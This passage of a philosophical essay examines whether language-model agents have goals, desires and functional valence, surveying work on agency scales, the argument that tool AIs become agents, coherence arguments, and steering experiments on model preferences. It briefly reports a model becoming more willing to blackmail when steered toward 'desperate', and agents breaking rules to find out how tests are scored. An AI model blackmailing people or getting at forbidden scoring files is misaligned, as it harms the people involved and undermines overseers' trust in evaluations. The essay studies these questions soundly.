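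In Hurley's view, it does require that goals and perceptions combine flexibly, so that the same goal leads to different actions in different circumstances, and that the agent can make mistakes. A thermostat has a simple version of this flexibility but can't make mistakes. If it heats a room to 22 degrees, nothing in the device itself determines whether it failed to reach 19 or succeeded in reaching 22. She thinks mistakes become possible when a system has more complex control, such as simulating alternative actions before choosing one, and a history that gives its states functions.

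Hurley admits that this isn't a conclusive answer. But having concepts doesn't solve the problem either. Suppose someone infers that Ann outranks Carl because Ann outranks Bob and Bob outranks Carl, but never makes the same inference about which tree has the most fruit. He may be applying a general rule badly, or correctly applying a rule that covers only social rank. Following the philosopher Saul Kripke, Hurley points out that it is just as hard to say what settles which rule a person who speaks a language is applying. That weakens Davidson's case, because it relies on language to explain how error is possible.

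In *Charting control-space*, Sterelny agrees with Hurley that many systems fall between an intentional agent and a machine that links stimuli to responses, but he doubts that everyday concepts such as belief and intention are the right way to map them. If he is right, asking whether Sheba had a reason may be less useful than finding out how she controls her pointing.

### Stages and scales

In *The Evolution of Agency* (2022), the psychologist Michael Tomasello gives a more systematic account of what lies between. He describes four forms of agency and uses living animals as models of the extinct ancestors in which each form arose.

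| Form of agency | Model | What it adds |
|---|---|---|
| Goal-directed | Lizard | Compares what it perceives with a goal, and acts or holds back |
| Intentional | Squirrel | Imagines alternative actions and chooses between them |
| Rational | Chimpanzee | Monitors its own decisions and understands causes |
| Socially normative | Human | Forms joint goals and follows shared standards |

This account is gradual in that each form builds on the one before. But each form also adds a new level of control, so the change comes in distinct steps, and someone who believes in differences in kind could accept the account. The order of the forms is also partly inferred. Today's lizards have been evolving for as long as today's squirrels, so lizard behaviour is only indirect evidence about a common ancestor.

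Dung uses his five scales to avoid ranking all systems in a single order. One system counts as more of an agent than another only if it scores at least as high on every scale and higher on at least one. A person with locked-in syndrome, who can move only her eyes, scores far higher than a cat on planning and acting for reasons, but the cat has more direct effect on the world, so neither ranks above the other. Simply calling both agents would hide these differences.

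Goal-directedness has a special place among the scales. Dung says a robot that moves entirely at random isn't an agent, even if it needs no help to move or knock things over, because its independence serves no purpose. The other four scales are conceptually independent of one another, so a system could be high on any of them and low on the rest. Acting for reasons is the most demanding. Dung proposes that a system acts for reasons if it has beliefs that it can combine with different goals and revise on new evidence, and can reflect on its reasons and endorse or reject them. He leaves open whether there are less sophisticated ways to qualify.

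Boyle would object to treating the scales as independent. If reason transforms desire and planning, then a person's planning isn't simply more of what a scrub jay does when it hides food. Dung's scales are still useful for comparing what systems can do, but they can't refute Boyle, because they are based on the assumption that the same scale applies to both the person and the scrub jay.

### Rules that change with use

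Kagan, Earp and colleagues (2026), in *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency*, distinguish three classes based on how a system's processing of its input changes over time. Here *I* is the input, *R* is the output and ε is random error.

| Class | Formula | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| I | R(t) = α(t) I(t) + ε(t) | The system only scales its input, by a factor α that doesn't depend on the input |
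| II | R(t) = T[I(t)] + ε(t) | A fixed rule *T* transforms the input and can draw on past inputs |
| III | Rₜ = Tₜ[Iₜ] + εₜ, with Tₜ₊₁ = G(Tₜ, Rₜ) | The rule itself changes after each output |

Kagan and colleagues claim that agents handle information in a qualitatively different way from other systems. They also claim that only Class III systems can be agents, but not that all of them are.

A hearing aid might multiply each sound by a gain that starts at 1. After each sound, the gain falls by 0.05 for every unit the output was above 5. If every sound has a strength of 10, the first four outputs are 10, 7.5, 6.25 and 5.6, and later outputs keep getting closer to 5. The hearing aid belongs to Class III because its past outputs change how it processes the next sound.

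Kagan and colleagues simulated electrical components to show how to detect such changes. One was a memristor, whose resistance depends on the voltages it has received. When they applied a regularly alternating voltage and plotted the current against it, the plot repeated the same loop, which indicates memory under a fixed rule. A second version also adjusted its own sensitivity, and its loop slowly drifted. This second component is in Class III although it doesn't learn anything, so the condition for Class III is easy to meet.

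The formulas make the boundaries between the classes look clearer than they are. Kagan and colleagues list on/off thermostats under both Class I and Class II. Their definition of Class I requires that one could recover the input from the output, apart from the noise, but we can't tell from "heating on" whether the room is at 10 degrees or 15. The boundary between Class II and Class III also depends on how we describe the system, as the line between reacting and learning did for DQN. If we count the hearing aid's gain as part of its memory, the device follows one fixed rule and belongs to Class II. Kagan and colleagues want agency to be an objective feature of a system, so they reject the idea that it depends on a frame of reference, but their own classification requires first choosing what counts as the rule and what counts as memory.

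### A real kind that includes machines

Davoody Beni (2026), in *Agency as a functional kind*, argues that agency is a genuine kind with an essential property that machines can also have. Gold is again a helpful comparison, because one property, its atomic structure, explains its colour, density and much else. Davoody Beni calls the corresponding property of agency "super-explanatory" and identifies it as the ability to make counterfactual models, which represent what would happen if one took a given action.

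The model-based learner that works out where a passage leads appears to have this ability, while AlexNet and the Q-learner with its three stored numbers don't. The proposal therefore separates agents from simpler adaptive systems, but it doesn't draw the line Davidson and McDowell want between humans and other animals.

Whether the property explains as much as it should is an empirical question. It explains why a rat stops pressing when its presses no longer make a difference. But representing outcomes doesn't explain a choice unless the animal also wants some outcomes more than others. Brain damage in rats can separate representing outcomes from wanting them, and a passive oracle would have no wants. Some cases are also borderline, such as the learner with the successor representation, which can predict only some outcomes of its actions. Davoody Beni makes the definition deliberately flexible,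 which helps it cover such systems but makes it harder to say which of them it excludes.

### Can a causal theory explain what action is?

Some philosophers sympathetic to McDowell think that a theory cannot explain agency by causes alone, without already using ideas such as reasons or acting correctly. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a common starting point, that desires and beliefs explain intentional action, although many philosophers now think that intentions play a separate role.

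Davidson himself identified the standard difficulty. A climber is holding another man on a rope. He wants to be rid of the weight and knows that he could do this by loosening his grip. The thought so unnerves him that his hands slip. His desire and belief caused the movement, but he didn't drop the man intentionally. We could require that the desire and belief cause the movement "in the right way". If this means "in the way that reasons lead to actions", the theory is circular. If it means some path through the nerves and muscles, the theory may fail to distinguish actions from accidents. Dretske's three conditions had a similar problem, since AlexNet satisfies them.

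There is a partial way out of the dilemma. When the climber slips, his hands open in the same way whether he wanted to let go quickly or slowly. When someone lowers a rope on purpose, her movements match the details of what she is trying to do, and she corrects them if the rope runs too fast. This difference is only in what depends on what, so a causal theory can use it without mentioning reasons. Critics have answered with stranger cases, such as a surgeon who reads a paralysed man's intentions and moves the man's arm to match them. It is unclear whether the man is acting, but it would still be unclear if a machine replaced the surgeon, and many people would then call the machine an artificial nerve.

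Nobody yet has a causal definition that handles every case. This is weak evidence for a difference in kind, because attempts to define fragility fail in similar ways, and fragile things aren't mysterious. The critics' distinction between what makes agency possible and what agency is makes a stronger point. Biologists can explain in detail how a cell works without agreeing on a definition of life. Similarly, engineers might build an agent, or train a program that reliably recognises agents, without being able to define one. But if that is right, the failure of causal definitions is no reason to think the system they built isn't an agent.

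## Does more responsive software come to resemble a motivated agent?

When someone asks a language-model agent to fix a bug, it reads files, runs tests and tries again if a test fails. It pursues a goal, at least by the more modest standards. But once the tests pass, it stops until someone gives it another task. A rat that has eaten its fill also stops pressing the lever, but a few hours later it gets hungry and looks for food again without being asked. If it is also thirsty, or hears a cat, it has to decide what to do first.

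### What motivation adds to a goal

A motivated agent has wants that outlast any one task and start activity without an outside prompt. It will also give up some of one thing it wants to get more of another. None of these features alone makes something a motivated agent. A thermostat keeps the same setting for years, and a route planner trades off time against tolls. Chai and Railton (2025), in *Agency in Humans and AI*, describe a robot vacuum cleaner that starts up from time to time to check how much dust is on the floor. A rat has all three features, and its hunger, thirst and fear together determine how it spends the day.

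Engineers could give software something similar. Suppose a company tells an agent to keep its website running, activates it every hour, and asks it to balance speed against cost. The agent now has standing aims that start and rank its activities, but the company set them. Chai and Railton point out that people still set most of the end goals of AI systems, while the systems can form only plans and sub-goals. Humans and other animals also form and revise their end goals.

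It is unclear how much the origin of an aim matters, since a rat does not choose to get hungry any more than software chooses its aim. How the aim works inside the system may matter more, and philosophers disagree about how it has to work to count as a desire.

### Two theories of desire

On the *dispositional* theory, wanting something means being disposed to act in ways that would bring it about if one's beliefs were true. Someone who wants coffee and believes there is some in the kitchen is disposed to go to the kitchen. It doesn't matter what the system is made of or who gave it the aim. If the company's agent reliably does what it expects will keep the website running, then it wants the website to run, for as long as the instruction remains in its input. Software could therefore acquire desires just by pursuing its aims more flexibly and for longer.

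The theory may count too many things as desires. The philosopher Warren Quinn imagined a man who is disposed to turn on every radio he sees, although he doesn't care about hearing anything and sees nothing good in having radios on. Many people doubt that he wants them on. GPT-OSS-20B, which picked up a useless key in 17% of its runs through a grid, may be more like this man than someone who wants keys.

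Defining desire as a disposition to act may also leave some desires out. Galen Strawson imagined "weather watchers", creatures rooted to the ground that hope for sunshine but have no disposition to do anything about it. If such creatures are possible, wanting doesn't require being disposed to act.

Timothy Schroeder, in *Three Faces of Desire* (2004), bases desire on learning instead. Desires usually move us to act, give us pleasure when they come true, and lead us to repeat what worked. Schroeder thinks the connection with learning is essential to desire, and that action and pleasure are normal effects of it. On his account, to want food is to represent it as a reward, which means the representation helps produce a signal that drives learning. He identifies this signal in mammals with dopamine release in certain parts of the brain. The man with the radios, on this account, has no desire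 for them to be on if he learns nothing from their coming on.

Schroeder's theory is much harder for language models to satisfy. Reinforcement learning adjusts a model's weights from outside, so the model need not represent anything as a reward, and this learning stops when engineers freeze the weights. On this theory, a frozen model would have no desires, however persistently it acted, unless it learned within a task from a signal of its own. The two theories can therefore lead to different conclusions about the most common kind of language-model agent. Greater responsiveness brings desires on the dispositional theory, but on Schroeder's only if it includes the right kind of learning.

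### Why tools might turn into agents

In 2011 Holden Karnofsky proposed that advanced AI could remain a tool. Google Maps, for example, works out the best route and displays it, but the user decides whether to take it. An agent would do the same calculation and then drive the car. Karnofsky thought it was a mistake to describe the tool as wanting anything.

The writer Gwern Branwen argues in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* that tools of this kind will lose out to agents, partly for economic reasons. Suppose a decision takes ten minutes of computing and ten minutes of checking by a person. If the computer becomes a hundred times faster, the decision still takes 10.1 minutes, so it is 20 / 10.1 ≈ 1.98 times as fast as before. As long as the person spends ten minutes checking, a faster computer cannot more than double the overall speed.

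The person's check may also become less useful. In "advanced chess", people play with the help of chess programs. At first the humans chose most moves and used the programs to catch blunders. Later they mostly picked from moves the programs suggested. Gwern writes that, from around 2007, games were increasingly decided by human mistakes, some as trivial as clicking on the wrong square.

The rest of the argument is that a system learns faster when it can choose its own tests. Suppose a program has to find the temperature at which a material fails, out of 1,000 possible settings. If it can choose each test, it can halve the range every time and finish in ten tests, because 2¹⁰ = 1,024. If someone else picks the settings at random, it will usually need hundreds. Gwern finds the same advantage at many levels, including a network's choice of which parts of its input to process most. He adds that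 an agent can always choose to only answer questions, so the best agent should be at least as good as the best tool. He notes that this assumes the agent has enough data to learn when acting doesn't help.

*Tools want to become agents* describes another way a tool could become an agent. If someone asks a powerful tool for the best plan to reach a goal with the available resources, the tool is itself one of those resources, so the best plan may be to run it as an agent. This can happen without the tool wanting it, as long as the tool answers correctly and the person follows the plan.

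The economic argument is strong. Chai and Railton cite a survey of 1,000 developers of business AI in which 99% were exploring or developing agents, although a developer could be "exploring" agents without building one. The argument about learning is weaker for language models, which gained much of their knowledge by predicting text that people had written and collected. Some of Gwern's "actions" also involve little agency, such as an image classifier concentrating on a panda's ears, which is not acting for a goal in any sense that would worry Karnofsky.

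Neither argument establishes that software will acquire lasting wants. A customer with a bug needs an agent that runs the tests without being told to, but has no use for one with projects of its own. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, a page on the website If Anyone Builds It, tries to connect the two by claiming that AIs tend to become "more driven" as training makes them more effective. That may be true of persistence within a task, since an agent that gives up at the first obstacle won't finish many difficult tasks. Showing that the drive continues after the task ends requires further evidence.

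### Does consistency bring goals with it?

Some people have argued that very capable systems will have goals because their choices will be consistent. Suppose a shopper prefers tea to coffee, coffee to cocoa, and cocoa to tea, and will pay a penny for each swap to something she prefers. She starts with tea and pays to swap it for cocoa, then for coffee, then for tea again. She has spent three pence and has the tea she started with. Proponents of *coherence arguments* conclude from cases like this that an agent should rank outcomes consistently. If its preferences also meet a few conditions about risk, it acts as if it were maximising *expected utility*, the average value of the possible outcomes weighted by their probabilities. On this view, a highly capable AI presumably wouldn't accept such losses, so it would have to be a maximiser of this kind.

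Rohin Shah (2018) replied in *Coherence arguments do not entail goal-directed behavior* that we can infer nothing from this about how such a system will behave. One can always invent a utility that rewards exactly what a system does, as Abel and colleagues also point out, so even a robot that only twitches maximises some utility perfectly. The shopper may be consistent too. She might enjoy holding cocoa and coffee for a while before going back to tea, and be happy to pay three pence for that. Her trades are a waste only if she cares about nothing except what she holds at the end. Shah sees no reason to assume that an AI's utility depends only on the state of the world at a given moment.

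Shah's logic is sound, and even *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior*, which disputes its importance, calls it "technically sound". *Literature Review on Goal-Directedness* gives the usual reply, which is to ask whether maximising a utility is the simplest explanation of what a system does. The twitching robot's utility fails this test, as did the mouse's supposed goal of taking exactly ten particular turns in the maze. Shah expects a system with an explicit utility function inside it to usually be goal-directed, because the function would have to be fairly simple.

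Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, makes a different objection, that consistency can make some behaviours more likely without ruling any out. She imagines an assistant that agrees to a gym membership for $5 a week, upgrades to one with morning classes for $7, and then accepts a $1 discount for going only in the evenings. It now pays $6 a week and can't attend the classes it paid extra for. If the assistant really has preferences for memberships and for money, and weighs them differently in each comparison, then it and its makers have a reason to change this, even if an observer could invent a utility function that makes its choices sensible. It may also lose out to more consistent competitors.

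Grace also compares two parked cars. In one, a couple are happily sitting together. In the other, one person wants to climb a mountain, the other wants to swim in the sea, and neither will give in. Neither car is moving, but we would expect the second to drive off once the argument ends. So what is happening inside a system can matter even if its behaviour so far fits many different utility functions.

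Grace thinks that becoming more consistent usually makes a system more goal-directed, because it stops working against itself. She doesn't know how strong the pressure toward consistency is, and observes that humans are still inconsistent after hundreds of thousands of years. She also accepts that the arguments may not apply to a system with nothing like preferences. Her reply makes it plausible that a system with conflicting wants will come to pursue them more effectively, but it doesn't explain how a system without wants would get any.

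### Bounded services

Eric Drexler, in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), argued that even very advanced AI could consist of many services, each doing a bounded task, such as translating a document or designing a circuit, with limited time and resources. Some services could develop better ones, so progress wouldn't require a single system with long-term aims. In a passage quoted in *Unfortunately, I think that tool AIs want to become agents*, Drexler also writes that the importance of concerns about the dangers of agents is "assumed, not debated".

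A service can choose its own actions, so Drexler's proposal is compatible with much of what Gwern says. The coding agent that stops when the tests pass is roughly such a service, and it shows that a system can act flexibly for a goal without any want that outlasts the task. But customers will also ask for work without a natural end, such as keeping a website running. An agent with that instruction already has a lasting desire on the dispositional theory, although it may have none on Schroeder's. Services are possible and often sufficient, but the proposal doesn't guarantee that developers will keep to short tasks.

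### A character with a goal

Much of the text that a language model learns to predict is about people who want things. Representing what a jealous husband wants and suspects helps the model continue a story about him. On the *role-play* view, a model told "you are an engineer who must fix this bug" likewise represents a character with that goal and produces what the character would do, without having the goal itself.

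In *Do bots feel bad?*, Williams (2026) follows Dung and Thormann in distinguishing two versions of this view. A model may pretend only now and then, when something in the prompt calls for it, or it may play a character all the time. On the second version, training on text teaches the model many characters, and later training makes it settle on one, the helpful Assistant. The prompt then supplies the task, but the Assistant may bring the same preferences to every task, such as a preference for refusing harmful requests.

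A model's goals probably don't all come from the prompt. Researchers at Anthropic, which makes the language model Claude, found that later training changed Claude's internal representations of emotion. Those for "brooding" and "reflective" became more active, and those for "playful" and "exuberant" became less active. The pattern was similar in ordinary conversations and dangerous situations, as one would expect if training had given the model a lasting character.

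It is harder to say whether anything really wants what the character wants. An actor playing Macbeth doesn't want the crown. Williams leans towards the view that a language model is like the actor, because its characters seem to depend on a fairly small set of internal features, much as an actor's performance depends on keeping in mind a plan to play a part, and human personalities don't seem to work this way. He calls this argument far from conclusive. Pierre Beckmann and Butlin have defended the alternative view that mental states in such systems, if there are any, belong to the characters.

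The comparison with an actor is also imperfect. An actor has wants of his own, such as money or applause, that explain why he is on stage, but nobody has found such wants behind a language model's characters. If there are none, the model has no offstage self and is less like an actor than the comparison suggests. Whether the agent is playing a role may make no difference to someone whose files it has deleted, but it matters for predicting what the agent will do next, because on the role-play view a change of character should change its apparent wants.

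### Preferences that fit together

If a system has wants that trade off, its choices between very different things should be consistent. Mantas Mazeika and colleagues (2025) tested this by asking language models which they preferred in many pairs of hypothetical states of the world, then fitting a utility function to the answers. Richard Ren, Mazeika and others (2026) extended the method to things that had supposedly happened to the model. As Williams describes it, they put transcripts of two conversations in the model's input, with one side labelled as the model's own, and asked which conversation had made it "more happy / less sad". They tested 56 models this way.

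To fit such answers, the researchers give each option an average value μ and a spread σ, since a model doesn't always answer the same way. The chance that it chooses A over B is then

P(A over B) = Φ((μ_A − μ_B) / √(σ_A² + σ_B²)),

where Φ converts the difference into a probability. If A has an average value of 1, B has 0, and both spreads are 1, the model should choose A about 76% of the time.

This is not trivial, despite Shah's argument, because 100 conversations form 4,950 possible pairs and the fitted function contains only 200 numbers. If a model's preferences were circular, no such function would predict its choices well. Ren and colleagues found that the models' answers were reasonably consistent, and more so in larger models. The models also rated how happy each conversation had made them on a scale from 1 to 7, and these ratings correlated moderately with the fitted values (0.47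 on average across 42 models).

These results show more clearly that the models answer consistently than that they want anything. Williams objects that a utility function can summarise a system's choices without causing them. A model may have learned that people prefer being thanked to being abused and answer accordingly, as an actor could answer for his character. The question also assumes that the model can be happy, and the model had to answer "A" or "B", so it couldn't say that neither conversation had any effect. The choices between hypothetical worlds have a similar weakness, because the model gives up nothing by picking an answer and its answer changes nothing.

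Ren and colleagues also gave models a command that ended the conversation. Models were more likely to use it in conversations with low fitted values, which comes closer to acting on a preference. But the effect was much stronger in some models than in others. A model trained to recognise inappropriate requests might also end those conversations because the requests are inappropriate, and separately report that the conversations made it sad.

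Oscar Gilg and colleagues (2026) tested whether something inside a model produces its choices. They had models choose between tasks and looked for a *direction*, a pattern of internal activity, whose strength tracked how much a model preferred each task. They then strengthened this pattern while the model was choosing, a technique called *steering*. Steering could make the model Gemma-3-27B choose a task it would normally pass over. Williams considers this the best evidence so far that a shared scale of value drives a language model's choices.

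The direction is at most part of what produces the model's normal choices, because removing it left them essentially unchanged. Steering had no effect in a larger model, Qwen-3.5-122B. The preferences also changed with the character the model was playing, as the role-play view predicts, so they may last only as long as the character does.

### Looking for good and bad inside a model

A preference need not involve anything like pleasure. Psychologists call the pleasantness or unpleasantness of a state its *valence*. Several studies in 2026 looked for *functional* valence in language models, meaning states that do what pleasant and unpleasant states do in animals, whether or not the model feels anything.

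Nicholas Sofroniew and colleagues at Anthropic had Claude Sonnet 4.5 read stories about characters with 171 different emotions, and extracted a direction in the model's internal activity for each emotion. The main difference among these directions had a correlation of 0.81 with how positive or negative people judge the emotions to be. Strengthening the "desperate" direction made the model more likely to blackmail someone in a test. But strengthening either "happy" or "sad" made blackmail less likely, so the model wasn't simply behaving worse when its state was more negative. The directions were also active when the model was dealing with the emotions of a user or a fictional character, so they may be closer to beliefs about who is feeling what than to feelings of the model's own.

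Andy Han, David Chalmers and Pavel Izmailov used reinforcement learning to train a small language model to navigate mazes. Squares marked with one emoji earned a reward, and squares marked with another incurred a penalty. The researchers found a direction in the model's activations that distinguished the two kinds of square and also responded to success and failure in mathematics problems. Steering the model towards the penalty end made it less confident, more likely to refuse requests, and prone to endless second thoughts. The same steering worked in models that had never seen a maze, so the direction seems to have existed before the maze training. Han and colleagues interpret it as an estimate of how well the system is doing relative to its goals. Williams points out that a cool-headed chess player can also keep track of how well a game is going without feeling much pleasure or displeasure.

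### News of a good or bad wind

In *Same Outcome, Different Readout*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) examined what a direction of this kind represents. Their models made fifteen moves in a maze described in text. At a fixed point, a wind carried the model to a square worth either +15 or −15 points. In some runs, a message three steps earlier announced where the wind would take it. The model couldn't avoid the wind, so the message gave it advance information without changing the outcome.

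In Qwen3-4B, a small model, a direction found when the score appeared as a number worked nearly as well when a sentence reported it. But a direction found in runs with an announcement ranked good outcomes above bad ones 83% of the time in those runs and only 58% of the time in runs without one, although the model received the same report of its score in both. Guessing would give 50%, so the direction kept only 8 of its 33 percentage points of advantage, or about 24%. It therefore can't be a simple measure of how good the outcome was. This doesn't rule out something like valence, because an expected loss and a surprising one may feel different to people too.

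Li and colleagues also tested whether the model used the direction. After an announcement, and before the wind arrived, the model moved differently depending on whether the news was good or bad. They measured this difference by comparing the probabilities of its four possible moves. If the model went north or east equally often after good news, but went north 26% of the time and east 74% after bad news, the difference would be 0.24. They then removed the direction from the model's activity in three layers. They did all this with the original model and with a copy trained by reinforcement learning on Han and colleagues' mazes.

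| | Before maze training | After maze training |
|---|---|---|
| Difference between moves after good and bad news | 0.2387 | 0.1125 |
| Same difference with the direction removed | 0.2345 | 0.0908 |
| Reduction | 0.0042 | 0.0217 |
| Reduction as a share of the original difference | 1.8% | 19.3% |

Before the maze training, the reduction was too small to distinguish from zero. The model reacted strongly to the news, but its reaction apparently didn't depend on this direction, at least in the layers tested. Steering the model by adding a natural amount of the direction still changed 3.8% of its moves, while random directions changed at most 1%. As in Gilg and colleagues' experiment, researchers could influence the model through a direction that its normal choices hardly depended on.

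After training, the reduction was clearly above zero, and the direction was much better at predicting how many points the model would still earn. Reinforcement learning therefore seems to have made the model rely more on an internal signal related to reward. But the jump from 1.8% to 19.3% overstates the change, because training also more than halved the model's reaction to the news. A reduction of 0.0217 would be about 9% of its reaction before training. Even after training, about four fifths of the reaction remained when the direction was removed. The comparison comes from one training run of one small model.

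A want should also make a system seek or avoid something. This experiment couldn't test that, because no move could prevent the wind.

### Could the signal teach the model anything?

Williams concludes that the evidence neither establishes functional valence in language models nor rules it out. The studies found internal states that vary between good and bad and respond to the situation, but beliefs about value could also vary and respond in this way. None of the studies showed that a model tries to change such a state for its own sake, as a person takes a painkiller for a headache. He suggests testing this by letting a model choose among three buttons whose effects it doesn't know. One would push its state in the good direction, one would push it in the bad direction, and one would do nothing. If the state works like pleasure, the model should come to prefer the first button, especially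 when it starts in a bad state.

Another of his proposals tests whether the signal drives learning. A model that has never trained on mazes would explore one in which some squares count as gold and others as mould. Nobody would tell it which squares were good, and its weights would stay fixed. After each move, the experimenters would steer it along Han and colleagues' direction, strongly towards the good end for gold, strongly towards the bad end for mould, and slightly towards the bad end for an ordinary step. They would then stop steering and check whether the model still sought gold and avoided mould. In a further round they would swap the signals, and the model should then start to prefer mould.

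If this worked, it would be important on Schroeder's theory, because a model with fixed weights would be learning from an internal reward signal. It still wouldn't show that the model wanted gold, because the experimenters would be producing the signal, whereas a rat's own brain produces one when the rat gets food. Williams also suggests blocking the direction when a model normally learns from being told that it was right or wrong. If the model then learned less, that would be evidence that it already uses the signal to learn. Even so, what it learned this way would last only as long as the conversation, unless something stored it.

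### Trying to find something out

People often explain each other's behaviour by what they wanted to know, as when a journalist breaks into an office to look for a document. In August 2026, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, similarly attributed some agents' unauthorised conduct mainly to what they were trying to find out. Such an explanation may require only a goal set by the task, even though it sounds like a motive. If an agent's task is to do well on a test, it helps to know how the test is scored. An agent that is good at choosing means will try to find this out, and it may break rules to do so if nothing it has learned counts strongly enough against breaking them.

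To show that an agent was curious beyond what its task required, researchers would need a version of the useless-key experiment. They could tell the agent how the scoring works, or make the scoring irrelevant to its task, and leave the forbidden files accessible. An agent that searched only to raise its score should then leave the files alone. If it still sought them out when doing so hurt its work on the task, and did the same in unrelated tasks and when playing other characters, a lasting desire to know would become a better explanation.
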